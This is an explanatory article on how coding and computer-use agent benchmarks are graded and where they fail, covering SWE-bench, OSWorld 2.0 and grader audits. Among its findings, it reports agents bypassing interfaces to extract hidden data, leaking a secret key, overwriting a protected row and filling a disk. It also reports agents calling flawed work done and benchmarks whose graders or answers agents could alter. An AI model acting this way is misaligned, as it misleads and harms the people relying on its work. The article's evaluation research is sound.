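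Suppose an agent writes the same function but calls it `read_type_hint`. The diagrams come out right, but when the grading software loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before any test checks a diagram. The solution is wrongly marked as a failure, which the agent could have avoided only by guessing the name.

A task from sympy, a program for symbolic mathematics, has the opposite fault. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, the answer should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave no remainder when divided by 17.

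This is a small repair, and models often made it correctly. However, the original pull request had fixed three issues, and its changes included making the function work when p is not prime. The benchmark's description came from only one of those issues, while the tests covered all three, so an agent that did everything in the description still failed.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 83.6% on the 500 tasks, and models had already reached 80.9%. The number of faulty tasks could be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks are unlikely to be too narrow, since o3 kept passing them, but they could be too easy to pass.

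Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, compared with at least 16.4% in OpenAI's audit. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, judged 14 invalid, and applied that rate to the other hard tasks. Both teams looked mainly at tasks that models failed, but OpenAI examined more than three times as many and had more people review each one. Whether a description is too vague is partly a matter of opinion, so the teams would probably have disagreed somewhat even about the same tasks.

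### Passing from memory

The human fixes in SWE-bench have been on the public internet for years, which creates a risk of *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. Jimenez and colleagues tested for this in 2023 by comparing models' performance on issues from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. The answers had much more opportunity to enter later models' training data.

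OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and GPT-5 had 15 turns to question the model being tested. A judge model rated how much the answers revealed. GPT-5 could have given away the solution in its questions, so another judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. When given only the ID of a task about usernames in Django, a framework for building websites, Gemini returned the task's description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI chose these examples because they were striking, and it does not report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. The examples therefore prove that contamination exists, but not how much it raised the scores.

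Contamination distorts scores especially when tests are too narrow. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, also from Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. A better programmer who had never seen the later version of Django would probably have failed this task. GPT-5.2's score went up because it knew the answer, which has little to do with fixing bugs in unfamiliar code.

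Knowing Django well is a skill employers pay for, but it doesn't carry over to a company's private software. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and a withdrawn recommendation

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to prevent both problems. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The human-written fixes average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in SWE-bench.

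To prevent false fails, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests. When the tests expected a function with a certain name, they told the agent that name, which would have fixed the problem with the pylint task. The researchers also ran the tests on the human fix several times and removed any that gave inconsistent results, and reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

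To limit contamination, the researchers published only 731 of the tasks, all from projects with copyleft licences. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms, so the researchers expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The researchers kept another 858 tasks secret and took the last 276 from private code bought from start-ups.

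Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks but only 9.1% of those from private code. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% and 15.7%, respectively. The models' familiarity with the public projects may explain part of the difference, but the companies' code may also be harder to work with, and these figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

The pass rate of leading models on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The starting figure is well below the results in the *SWE-Bench Pro* paper, so it probably comes from a different test setting. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark as well.

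An automated filter analyzed the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each repository, ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before reading the filter's analysis.

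| | Agents with a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 731 public tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of the 731 where weak tests were the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The human reviewers were harsher than the agents, and the two groups differed most on tests that check too little. Such tests are hard to notice because they produce no error. To find one, a reviewer has to imagine an incomplete fix that would pass. The other common faults were tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out something the tests require, and instructions that suggest the wrong behaviour.

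Both counts may be too low because nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks more closely. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Models can pass tasks counted as broken. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so at least 105 of its passes must be on broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 must be. In some cases, weak tests may have accepted an incomplete fix. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail, or solved the task properly despite poor instructions. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so it is hard to say what an improvement from 75% to 80% would mean.

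OpenAI attributes these problems to drawing the tasks from pull requests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion among people who know the project, so the tests aren't designed to pass every acceptable solution. OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch, which would cost far more per task.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

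Audits of failed attempts mostly find tests that are too strict. Auditors have to examine the attempts that passed to find out how often tests are too lenient. Jimenez and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests alone could not guarantee good code, since model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written patches. Two of them maintained scikit-learn, one Sphinx and one pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one, and decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes. The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

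Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes. All 47 had passed the tests and maintainers had merged them, but the reviewers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If the reviewers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjustment assumes that reviewers are as hard on human patches as on AI ones. This seems reasonable but may not be exactly true, since reviewers could sometimes have recognised a fix that was already in their project.

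Some of the rejected patches were false passes, because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those patches completed the task depends on whether the task was to fix the bug or to produce code worth keeping in the project. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, and tests would not have shown this difference.

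The choice of verifier changes how capable the models appear. METR estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, but the direction of the difference is clear.

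METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems, and newer models might do better. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, on old issues from a quarter of the benchmark's projects. METR found signs that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak, and the evidence faded when METR included only the leading model of each period.

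METR also looked for false fails and found hardly any. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%.

The results differ mainly because OpenAI and METR selected their samples differently. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model would keep failing. METR's 31 patches came from a trial run and a later check. They weren't a random sample either, but nobody had picked them because a model was stuck. They also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct fix, while METR counted rejected patches that a maintainer would merge. If an agent wrote a bad patch for a task with unfair tests, METR would treat the rejection as correct. Finally, 27 issues is a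 small sample, so the true share could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 19%.

Both kinds of error can affect models' rankings as well as their scores. Being good at guessing names helps a model on the unfair tasks, and models get no credit for writing careful code.

### Proofs instead of tests

A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, not just the ones a test tries. In formal verification, someone states a property of the program in a precise language (the specification) and writes a proof that the program has it. A proof checker then confirms every step. Until recently, formal verification took experts years, so few projects attempted it.

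Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. The proofs show that the compiled program will not crash on any input up to a certain size.

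Claude's proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the input size limit as 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not try them all.

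According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

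Nobody needs to read those 180 million lines, because the checker has checked them. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people must still examine everything the proof assumes, including the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker. Proving properties of the compiled program helps, because the compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, can no longer introduce a mistake after the proof.

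A verified program can still depend on software that contains mistakes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needed to run. The proof did not cover the runtime.

The larger gap is between the property proved and the one users want. A date library that returned 1 January for every input would never crash, so a proof that it never crashes would be valid. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) deals with bugs like the date library's, in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

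A stronger specification is possible when someone has already written down what the software should do. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that format. Most issues in a repository have no such standard. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. The user who opened the pylint issue gave one example and asked for "something like" it, so someone would have to define exactly which type hints the diagrams should show, and how, before a proof could begin.

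## Desktops, phones and office software, 2024–2026

An agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots sees only the small part of the computer's state that is on the screen at any moment, while an agent in a code repository can open any file.

### What a screenshot leaves out

Suppose an agent has just changed a price in a spreadsheet. The screenshot shows the new price and perhaps 30 rows of the sheet, but not the rows further down, the other sheets or the other files in the folder. If the agent hasn't saved its work, any program that reads the file on disk will find the old price. The screenshot doesn't show the clipboard either, so an agent that copied something earlier may have to paste it to find out what it was. A download or backup running in the background may not appear on the screen until it finishes or fails.

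The screenshot is also slightly out of date by the time the agent acts on it. In a hotel booking task from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark released in June 2026, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the page. A person would close it without much thought, but the agent clicks where the screenshot showed the close button, and by then the pop-up has moved.

A task can start in the wrong state if its setup script acts before an application has loaded. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, describes a task in which the agent has to copy a picture to the user's cursor position in a document. A setup script opens the document and presses the down key eight times, which should put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, the key presses have no effect and the agent starts with the cursor in the wrong place.

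### OSWorld and its checkers

Xie and colleagues released the original OSWorld in April 2024, with 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use programs such as the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose state can be saved as a snapshot and restored before the next attempt. *ProSoftArena* (2026) does the same with 13 professional programs on Windows.

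After restoring the snapshot, OSWorld's software opens the files and programs the task needs. The agent receives an instruction and a view of the machine, which can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree like the one in WebArena, or both. It responds with short pieces of Python code that move the mouse or press keys. When the agent declares that it has finished, a checker for that task fetches part of the final state, such as a file or a browser setting, and compares it with the target. The checker can use internal application data that the agent never sees, according to systems-analysis.ru.

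In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% of its normal size. The user complains that the cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit", which it can do with the zoom bar. The checker then tests only whether the zoom level is lower than before. Epoch AI, which reviewed every OSWorld task, points out that any reduction would pass, however large.

| Final zoom level | Did the agent do what the user wanted? | Verdict |
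|---|---|---|
| 260% | No, nothing changed | Fail |
| 259% | Hardly | Pass |
| 130% | Yes | Pass |
| 10% | No, the cells are now too small to read | Pass |

A lower limit would remove the worst false pass, but someone would have to decide how far "a little bit" goes.

Other checkers were too strict. One task was to find rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its checker also required a time of noon on both days, which the user never mentioned. In all, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Many more were vague. One task was to align a text box on a slide to the right, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this clearly meant the text or the box.

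About 8% of OSWorld's tasks are deliberately impossible, as are some in WebArena. An agent that called every task impossible would therefore have scored about 8%, higher than the roughly 5% GPT-4o scored in XLANG Lab's tests in July 2025.

### Three hundred repairs

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld's tasks before releasing them. Over the next 15 months, other organisations reported about 300 problems, and a team of around ten people spent two months fixing them. The result, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

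Some of the faults came from good solutions that nobody had anticipated. XLANG Lab had marked one task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, as impossible, but agents found an extension that did it. Another task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Agents that selected both paragraphs together also changed the empty line between them, unlike agents that selected them one at a time. XLANG Lab decided that both results should pass.

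Results also depended on the speed of the computer running the test. At one stage, LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time, which an agent could easily mistake for a failed click. Some tasks that used live websites had broken when the sites changed. The team mostly repaired checkers and left the instructions alone, so that new scores would stay close to old ones. Epoch AI nonetheless found that another 10% or so of the instructions had changed since July 2025, and warned that such repairs can make agents appear to have improved. The number of tasks also varies, because XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website accepts results on either all 369 tasks or the 361 that don't need Google Drive.

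In July 2025, the best agent, CoACT-1, completed 60.76% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for the college students who had tried them for the original study. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%. If 10% of the tasks have serious errors, that leaves little room for improvement, though not every error lowers an agent's score, as the zoom task shows.

AndroidWorld, which Rawles and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same approach for phones. It has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, and its checkers read the phone's files, settings and app databases through a connection meant for developers. If the task is to send a text message, the checker searches the phone's records for a message with the right number and wording. The software picks new names, numbers and dates for each run, so an agent can't pass by repeating a memorised series of taps.

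### OSWorld 2.0: a reimbursement claim across five sources

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. Few jobs consist only of tasks this small, such as adding page numbers to a document, so *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduces 108 longer workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one of them, the user asks the agent to submit a claim for travel expenses. The instruction is a single sentence, and the agent has to find almost everything else:

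- The account codes and the rules for attachments are in a guideline that is already open.
- Receipts and tickets are in an email account, mixed with irrelevant ones.
- The matching charges are on a bank's website.
- The employee's personal details are in an old expense report.
- A new email arrives while the agent is working and changes what it should claim.

The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before it submits the claim.

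For such tasks, the researchers host 31 websites of their own, including email, a bank, team chat and a visa application portal. They can reset the sites and read the sites' data, as WebArena's developers can with theirs. When a task starts, the names, dates and amounts in the messages match those in the files and accounts, except where the task includes a deliberate conflict. In ten tasks, the environment changes while the agent works, for instance when an email or chat message arrives.

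The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulates a user who answers the agent's questions. It is given a limited set of facts about the task and is meant to answer only from those. This lets the researchers test whether an agent asks questions when it should, without needing a person to answer them, but only six of the 108 tasks depend on the simulated user.

When the agent finishes, checkers compare the final state with a list of checkpoints, 27.25 per task on average. The order in which the agent met them doesn't matter, so these are outcome checks, but much finer than a single pass or fail. Programs check most of them. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any task. They assess things such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits its recipient. The judges use yes-or-no checklists, which the researchers tested on correct results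 and on wrong ones that looked similar.

Before release, the researchers also checked the scoring for false passes and false fails. A coding agent wrote tests of each checker, two people completed each task, and several AI agents attempted it. For example, a route checker that examines only the stops on the way would wrongly accept a driving route when the user asked for the shortest walk. A correct result might also lose a point for harmless formatting. If a task had too many valid results to check, the researchers made the instruction stricter or dropped the task. Their paper doesn't give a measured rate for either mistake, so it is hard to say how many remain.

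### Completed tasks and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has two scores, and people often confuse them. *RSIAgent* gives the definitions. If s is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on a task, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ N

partial score = 100 × (sum of s over all tasks) ÷ N

Epoch AI explains that a task counts towards the binary score only if every checkpoint passes. An agent that completes one task out of four and makes no progress on the rest has a binary score and a partial score of 25. An agent that gets 90% of the way through all four has a partial score of 90 but a binary score of 0. Which agent is more useful depends on how much work it takes to find and finish the missing 10%.

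At launch, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum thinking and permission to send several actions at once. It completed 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%, at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%, at about $26 per task.

The binary score is low partly because an agent fails a task if it misses any one checkpoint. An agent that met each of 27 checkpoints 97% of the time would complete about 44% of tasks if its errors were independent. Models did worse on longer tasks, and none of those Yuan and colleagues compared by task length completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

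The two scores can also rank agents differently. Snorkel AI, which worked on *OSWorld 2.0*, lists two results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its leaderboard for the benchmark. With medium thinking, the model completed 9.3% of the tasks and had a partial score of 33.9%. With maximum thinking, its partial score rose to 41.5%, but it completed 8.3% of the tasks. The completion rates differ by one task, so more thinking probably didn't make the model worse at finishing tasks, but there is no sign that it helped it finish more.

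### How hidden state caused failures

Yuan and colleagues report that agents did worst when they had to work out something the instruction did not state, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice a change during the task. Agents rarely failed because they could not click or write code. To find the causes of failure, the researchers tagged each task with the difficulties it contains, then examined attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. For each difficulty, they recorded whether the agent had handled it, failed because of it or never really faced it.

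A purchase-order task shows several of these at once. The agent must review requests and add the approved purchases to a workbook. While it reads one request, a message in the team chat overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors again. The agent could open the chat at any time, but it has no reason to if it assumes nothing has changed since it last looked. Opus 4.7 handled the workbook properly but missed one colleague's approval of a purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

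In the expenses task, the agents had a different problem. Opus 4.7 found much of the evidence and carried it through a long series of screens, but it got some of the allowances and attachments wrong in the submitted claim, even though that information had been on the screen earlier. An agent hundreds of steps into a task can't use a detail it has forgotten unless it goes back to look. The agents rarely did this kind of repair, and spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and fixing them.

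In a visa application with missing financial documents, the weaker agents simply submitted the incomplete form. They could have asked the simulated user.

The conclusion about hidden state relies mainly on the researchers' reading of why each attempt failed. This is more informative than an average but more open to judgement. The average scores alone would not support the conclusion. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9% on tasks that require visual precision, and both it and GPT-5.5 scored 45% to 46% on tasks that change along the way. Tasks with a lot of hidden state may also be harder for other reasons.

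An experiment with a different harness supports their conclusion. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work among three roles. A manager keeps a written record of what the task requires and what is finished, but can't touch the computer. An executor carries out one part of the task and then loses its memory of the details. An auditor inspects the computer, but can't change anything, and reports what the executor actually did. Something can be marked complete in the record only on the basis of the auditor's findings.

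With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 8.3% of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 2.8% in the benchmark's original results. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 20.0% to 34.3%. The record probably helped, but the harness also let the agent choose between screen and command-line tools, so some of the gain may come from those tools.

Yuan and colleagues found that agents sometimes got around the limits on what they could see. In 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents extracted hidden application data in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. An outcome check will usually accept these results. The researchers also ran separate safety checks on some tasks and found problems that the score doesn't reflect. One agent published a secret access key along with the code it had to upload. Another noticed that the disk had 398 MB left but still downloaded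 372 MB of audio, which filled it.

### Scores since June 2026

Later results are hard to compare because most come from the companies that built the agents. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official list had not changed between 25 June and early September. A new release of the benchmark on 8 August changed some tasks and their grading. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes an "offline" subset of that release with 82 of the 108 tasks, and some developers report results only for this subset.

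The table combines the original results, Snorkel AI's own runs and the developers' figures listed by Steel.dev, which also tracks WebArena scores. Figures can be compared, with care, within a column but not between columns.

| Agent | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel AI |
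| Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, which built Sai |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |

The share of tasks completed has clearly gone up since launch, but it is harder to tell by how much. Snorkel AI lists a second result for Claude Opus 5 with the same effort and tool settings, at 44.33% completed and 77.67% partial, and does not explain the difference. The gap between Opus 5's two results is larger than the gap between the lower one and Opus 4.8's result. Fable 5.1's 41.7% may be the highest in the table partly because Anthropic changed the test.

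Sai has a higher partial score than Snorkel AI's run of Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) mistook Sai's 73% partial score for a success rate and wrote that Sai could handle about three-quarters of such tasks without human intervention. Sai completed only 28.25% of them, so a company that planned for people to step in on 27% of tasks would need them on about 72%.

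### OSWorld-Pro looks at the steps

A partial score based on the final state still gives no credit for useful work that leaves no trace there, and it doesn't show where an agent got stuck. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems by checking the agent's process. The benchmark, from the chip company NVIDIA, divides 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task. The subgoals build on one another. The tasks use more applications than OSWorld's, and some run on unusual versions of Linux.

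People first spent more than 5,000 hours labelling each step of existing attempts. They recorded the step's subgoal, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The researchers then looked for a model that could do this labelling, and chose GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning. It reads the whole attempt at once, including up to hundreds of screenshots.

The judge agreed with the human labels on whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to a second person's 95.6%. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. Its verdicts on whole tasks are less certain than those on single subgoals, because the benchmark's main score counts a task only if the agent completed every subgoal that was possible. With an average of 9.2 subgoals per task, the judge would get them all right in only about 57% of tasks if its errors were independent.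 The real figure should be higher, because errors probably cluster in the confusing attempts.

Claude Opus 5 completed every possible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks. The paper's abstract contrasts this with the same model's 83.4% on OSWorld, though elsewhere the paper attributes that score only to "the top Opus model". The tasks differ from OSWorld's and involve more applications, so the gap does not show that scoring subgoals is stricter than scoring results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 77.7%. With 305 tasks, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

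Some weaker models fell much further. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% here, and only 10.1% on the tasks with unfamiliar Linux versions or desktops. The labels help to explain the drop, since only 39% of its clicks made progress, compared with 89% for Opus 5, and it often missed the button it was trying to press.

The steps also revealed waste in successful attempts. In one attempt that a final check would have passed, Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. When a subgoal was impossible, Opus 5 gave up after 9.5 steps on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 kept trying for 39.8. It can be hard to tell from screenshots whether a menu option does not exist or the agent has not found it yet. Human labellers also agreed less about whether a subgoal was impossible than about whether it was complete.

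### Office files, through the screen or through code

Microsoft's office programs are more widely used at work than Ubuntu, and by late 2026 the best agents could operate them almost perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents worked only from screenshots, with no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. In a simple example, the agent has to fill in one total in a spreadsheet, and the program checks that the total is correct and that no other cell has changed.

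Fixed checks like these suit tasks with few correct results. *PPT-Eval* has 120 PowerPoint tasks that many different slides could satisfy, so it uses written scoring guides for each task, which also deduct points for unnecessary changes and poor design.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each averaged 98%. This score includes partial credit, so it isn't comparable to the share of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that agents complete. The top models lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks, so it earned roughly half the available credit on those two. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but found no fair way to separate the best models by their skill with a browser.

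The word "solved" in the title seems right for these tasks, but the tasks leave out much of what made OSWorld 2.0 difficult. Each comes with a short brief and its files, and the agent does not have to search five accounts for the facts or notice an email that changes the job.

Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models the same briefs and files and letting them run code and view images. The top models scored two to three points higher this way. An attempt cost $0.087 instead of $0.17 with Terra, and $0.94 instead of $2.90 with Opus 5.5. The savings were larger on a set of longer banking tasks, at about 80% for Terra.

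With code, an agent can read every cell in a spreadsheet as text, including those off the screen, and change hundreds of them at once. Agents can also use code in older benchmarks that people take as tests of clicking. Epoch AI estimates that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only a terminal, and replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. But an agent can damage a file by bypassing the program that people use to edit it, as GPT-5.5 did when it overwrote a row in the purchase-order workbook.

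In the browser, the agents lost points mostly by misreading the screen, and several of the best models lost none to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Reading errors caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined in detail.

The agents usually did not report these losses. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the agent reporting the work as done, without mentioning any limit. An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence that the work is correct. The agents were not necessarily hiding mistakes. If an agent reads an 8 as a 3 and types the 3 into a table, the table will look right to it when it checks. Running the task again would often not reveal the mistake either. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

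## Checking the graders: audits and model judges, 2025–2026

Researchers had found bad grading scripts and unfair tests in one benchmark after another, and in 2025 several teams began comparing graders across benchmarks. They also measured how well language models grade tasks, since a model can judge tasks that have no grading script.

### Two conditions behind a score

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) separate two conditions that a benchmark score depends on. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill that the developers want to measure. A task that sends the agent to a deleted website lacks task validity, even with a perfect grader. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an attempt if, and only if, the attempt succeeded. An otherwise sound task lacks it if the grading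 script accepts a red kettle when the agent was asked for a blue one.

Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into specific questions. Does the software remove everything left by the last attempt? Has anyone shown that the task is possible by writing a program that solves it? Would a grader that looks for a phrase pass an agent that listed every possible answer or put "not" in front of the right one? Does a grader that compares the final state with a target also detect changes to things the agent should have left alone? The checklist also covers reporting, such as whether the developers disclose known faults.

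Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The faults varied widely in size. WebArena's scores were 1.4% to 5.2% too high, because its text matching ignored irrelevant additions and its model judge accepted an empty reply as a correct "N/A". KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Its grader tested each program on random numbers, but the inputs always had the same size and layout, so it also passed programs that would fail on any other size or layout.

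In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The grader checks the database correctly, but an unchanged database doesn't show whether the agent understood the ticket rules or did nothing.

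Faults can also lower a score. In OSWorld's Chrome section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because live websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points, the largest drop possible, since 13 is 28% of 46.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Even an accurate grader gives unreliable results if the agent can change the tests or read the answers. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, let agents change files that included the tests, so an agent could have scored 100% without completing any tasks. KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

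A suspiciously high success rate can reveal this kind of gap. While checking CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents kept passing one type of attack. An agent could trigger the sign of success directly, without attacking the website. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed this shortcut.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and other audits found many benchmarks where an agent could earn credit without doing the task, mainly because the developers had not isolated the agent from the answers and the grader.

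### A review of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 published attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately examined the screenshots, actions and written reasoning of every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels. These included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. For the 46 attempts that people did not review, the researchers used the label that both models had given.

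The benchmarks were wrong about 23 of the 150 attempts (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had done the task in 16 of these cases (10.7%, interval 6.7% to 16.6%), and the task was broken in the other seven (4.7%, interval 2.3% to 9.3%).

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files, settings and application data | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 (3.5%) | 0 |
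| WebArena | The answer, the page's address and its content | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 |
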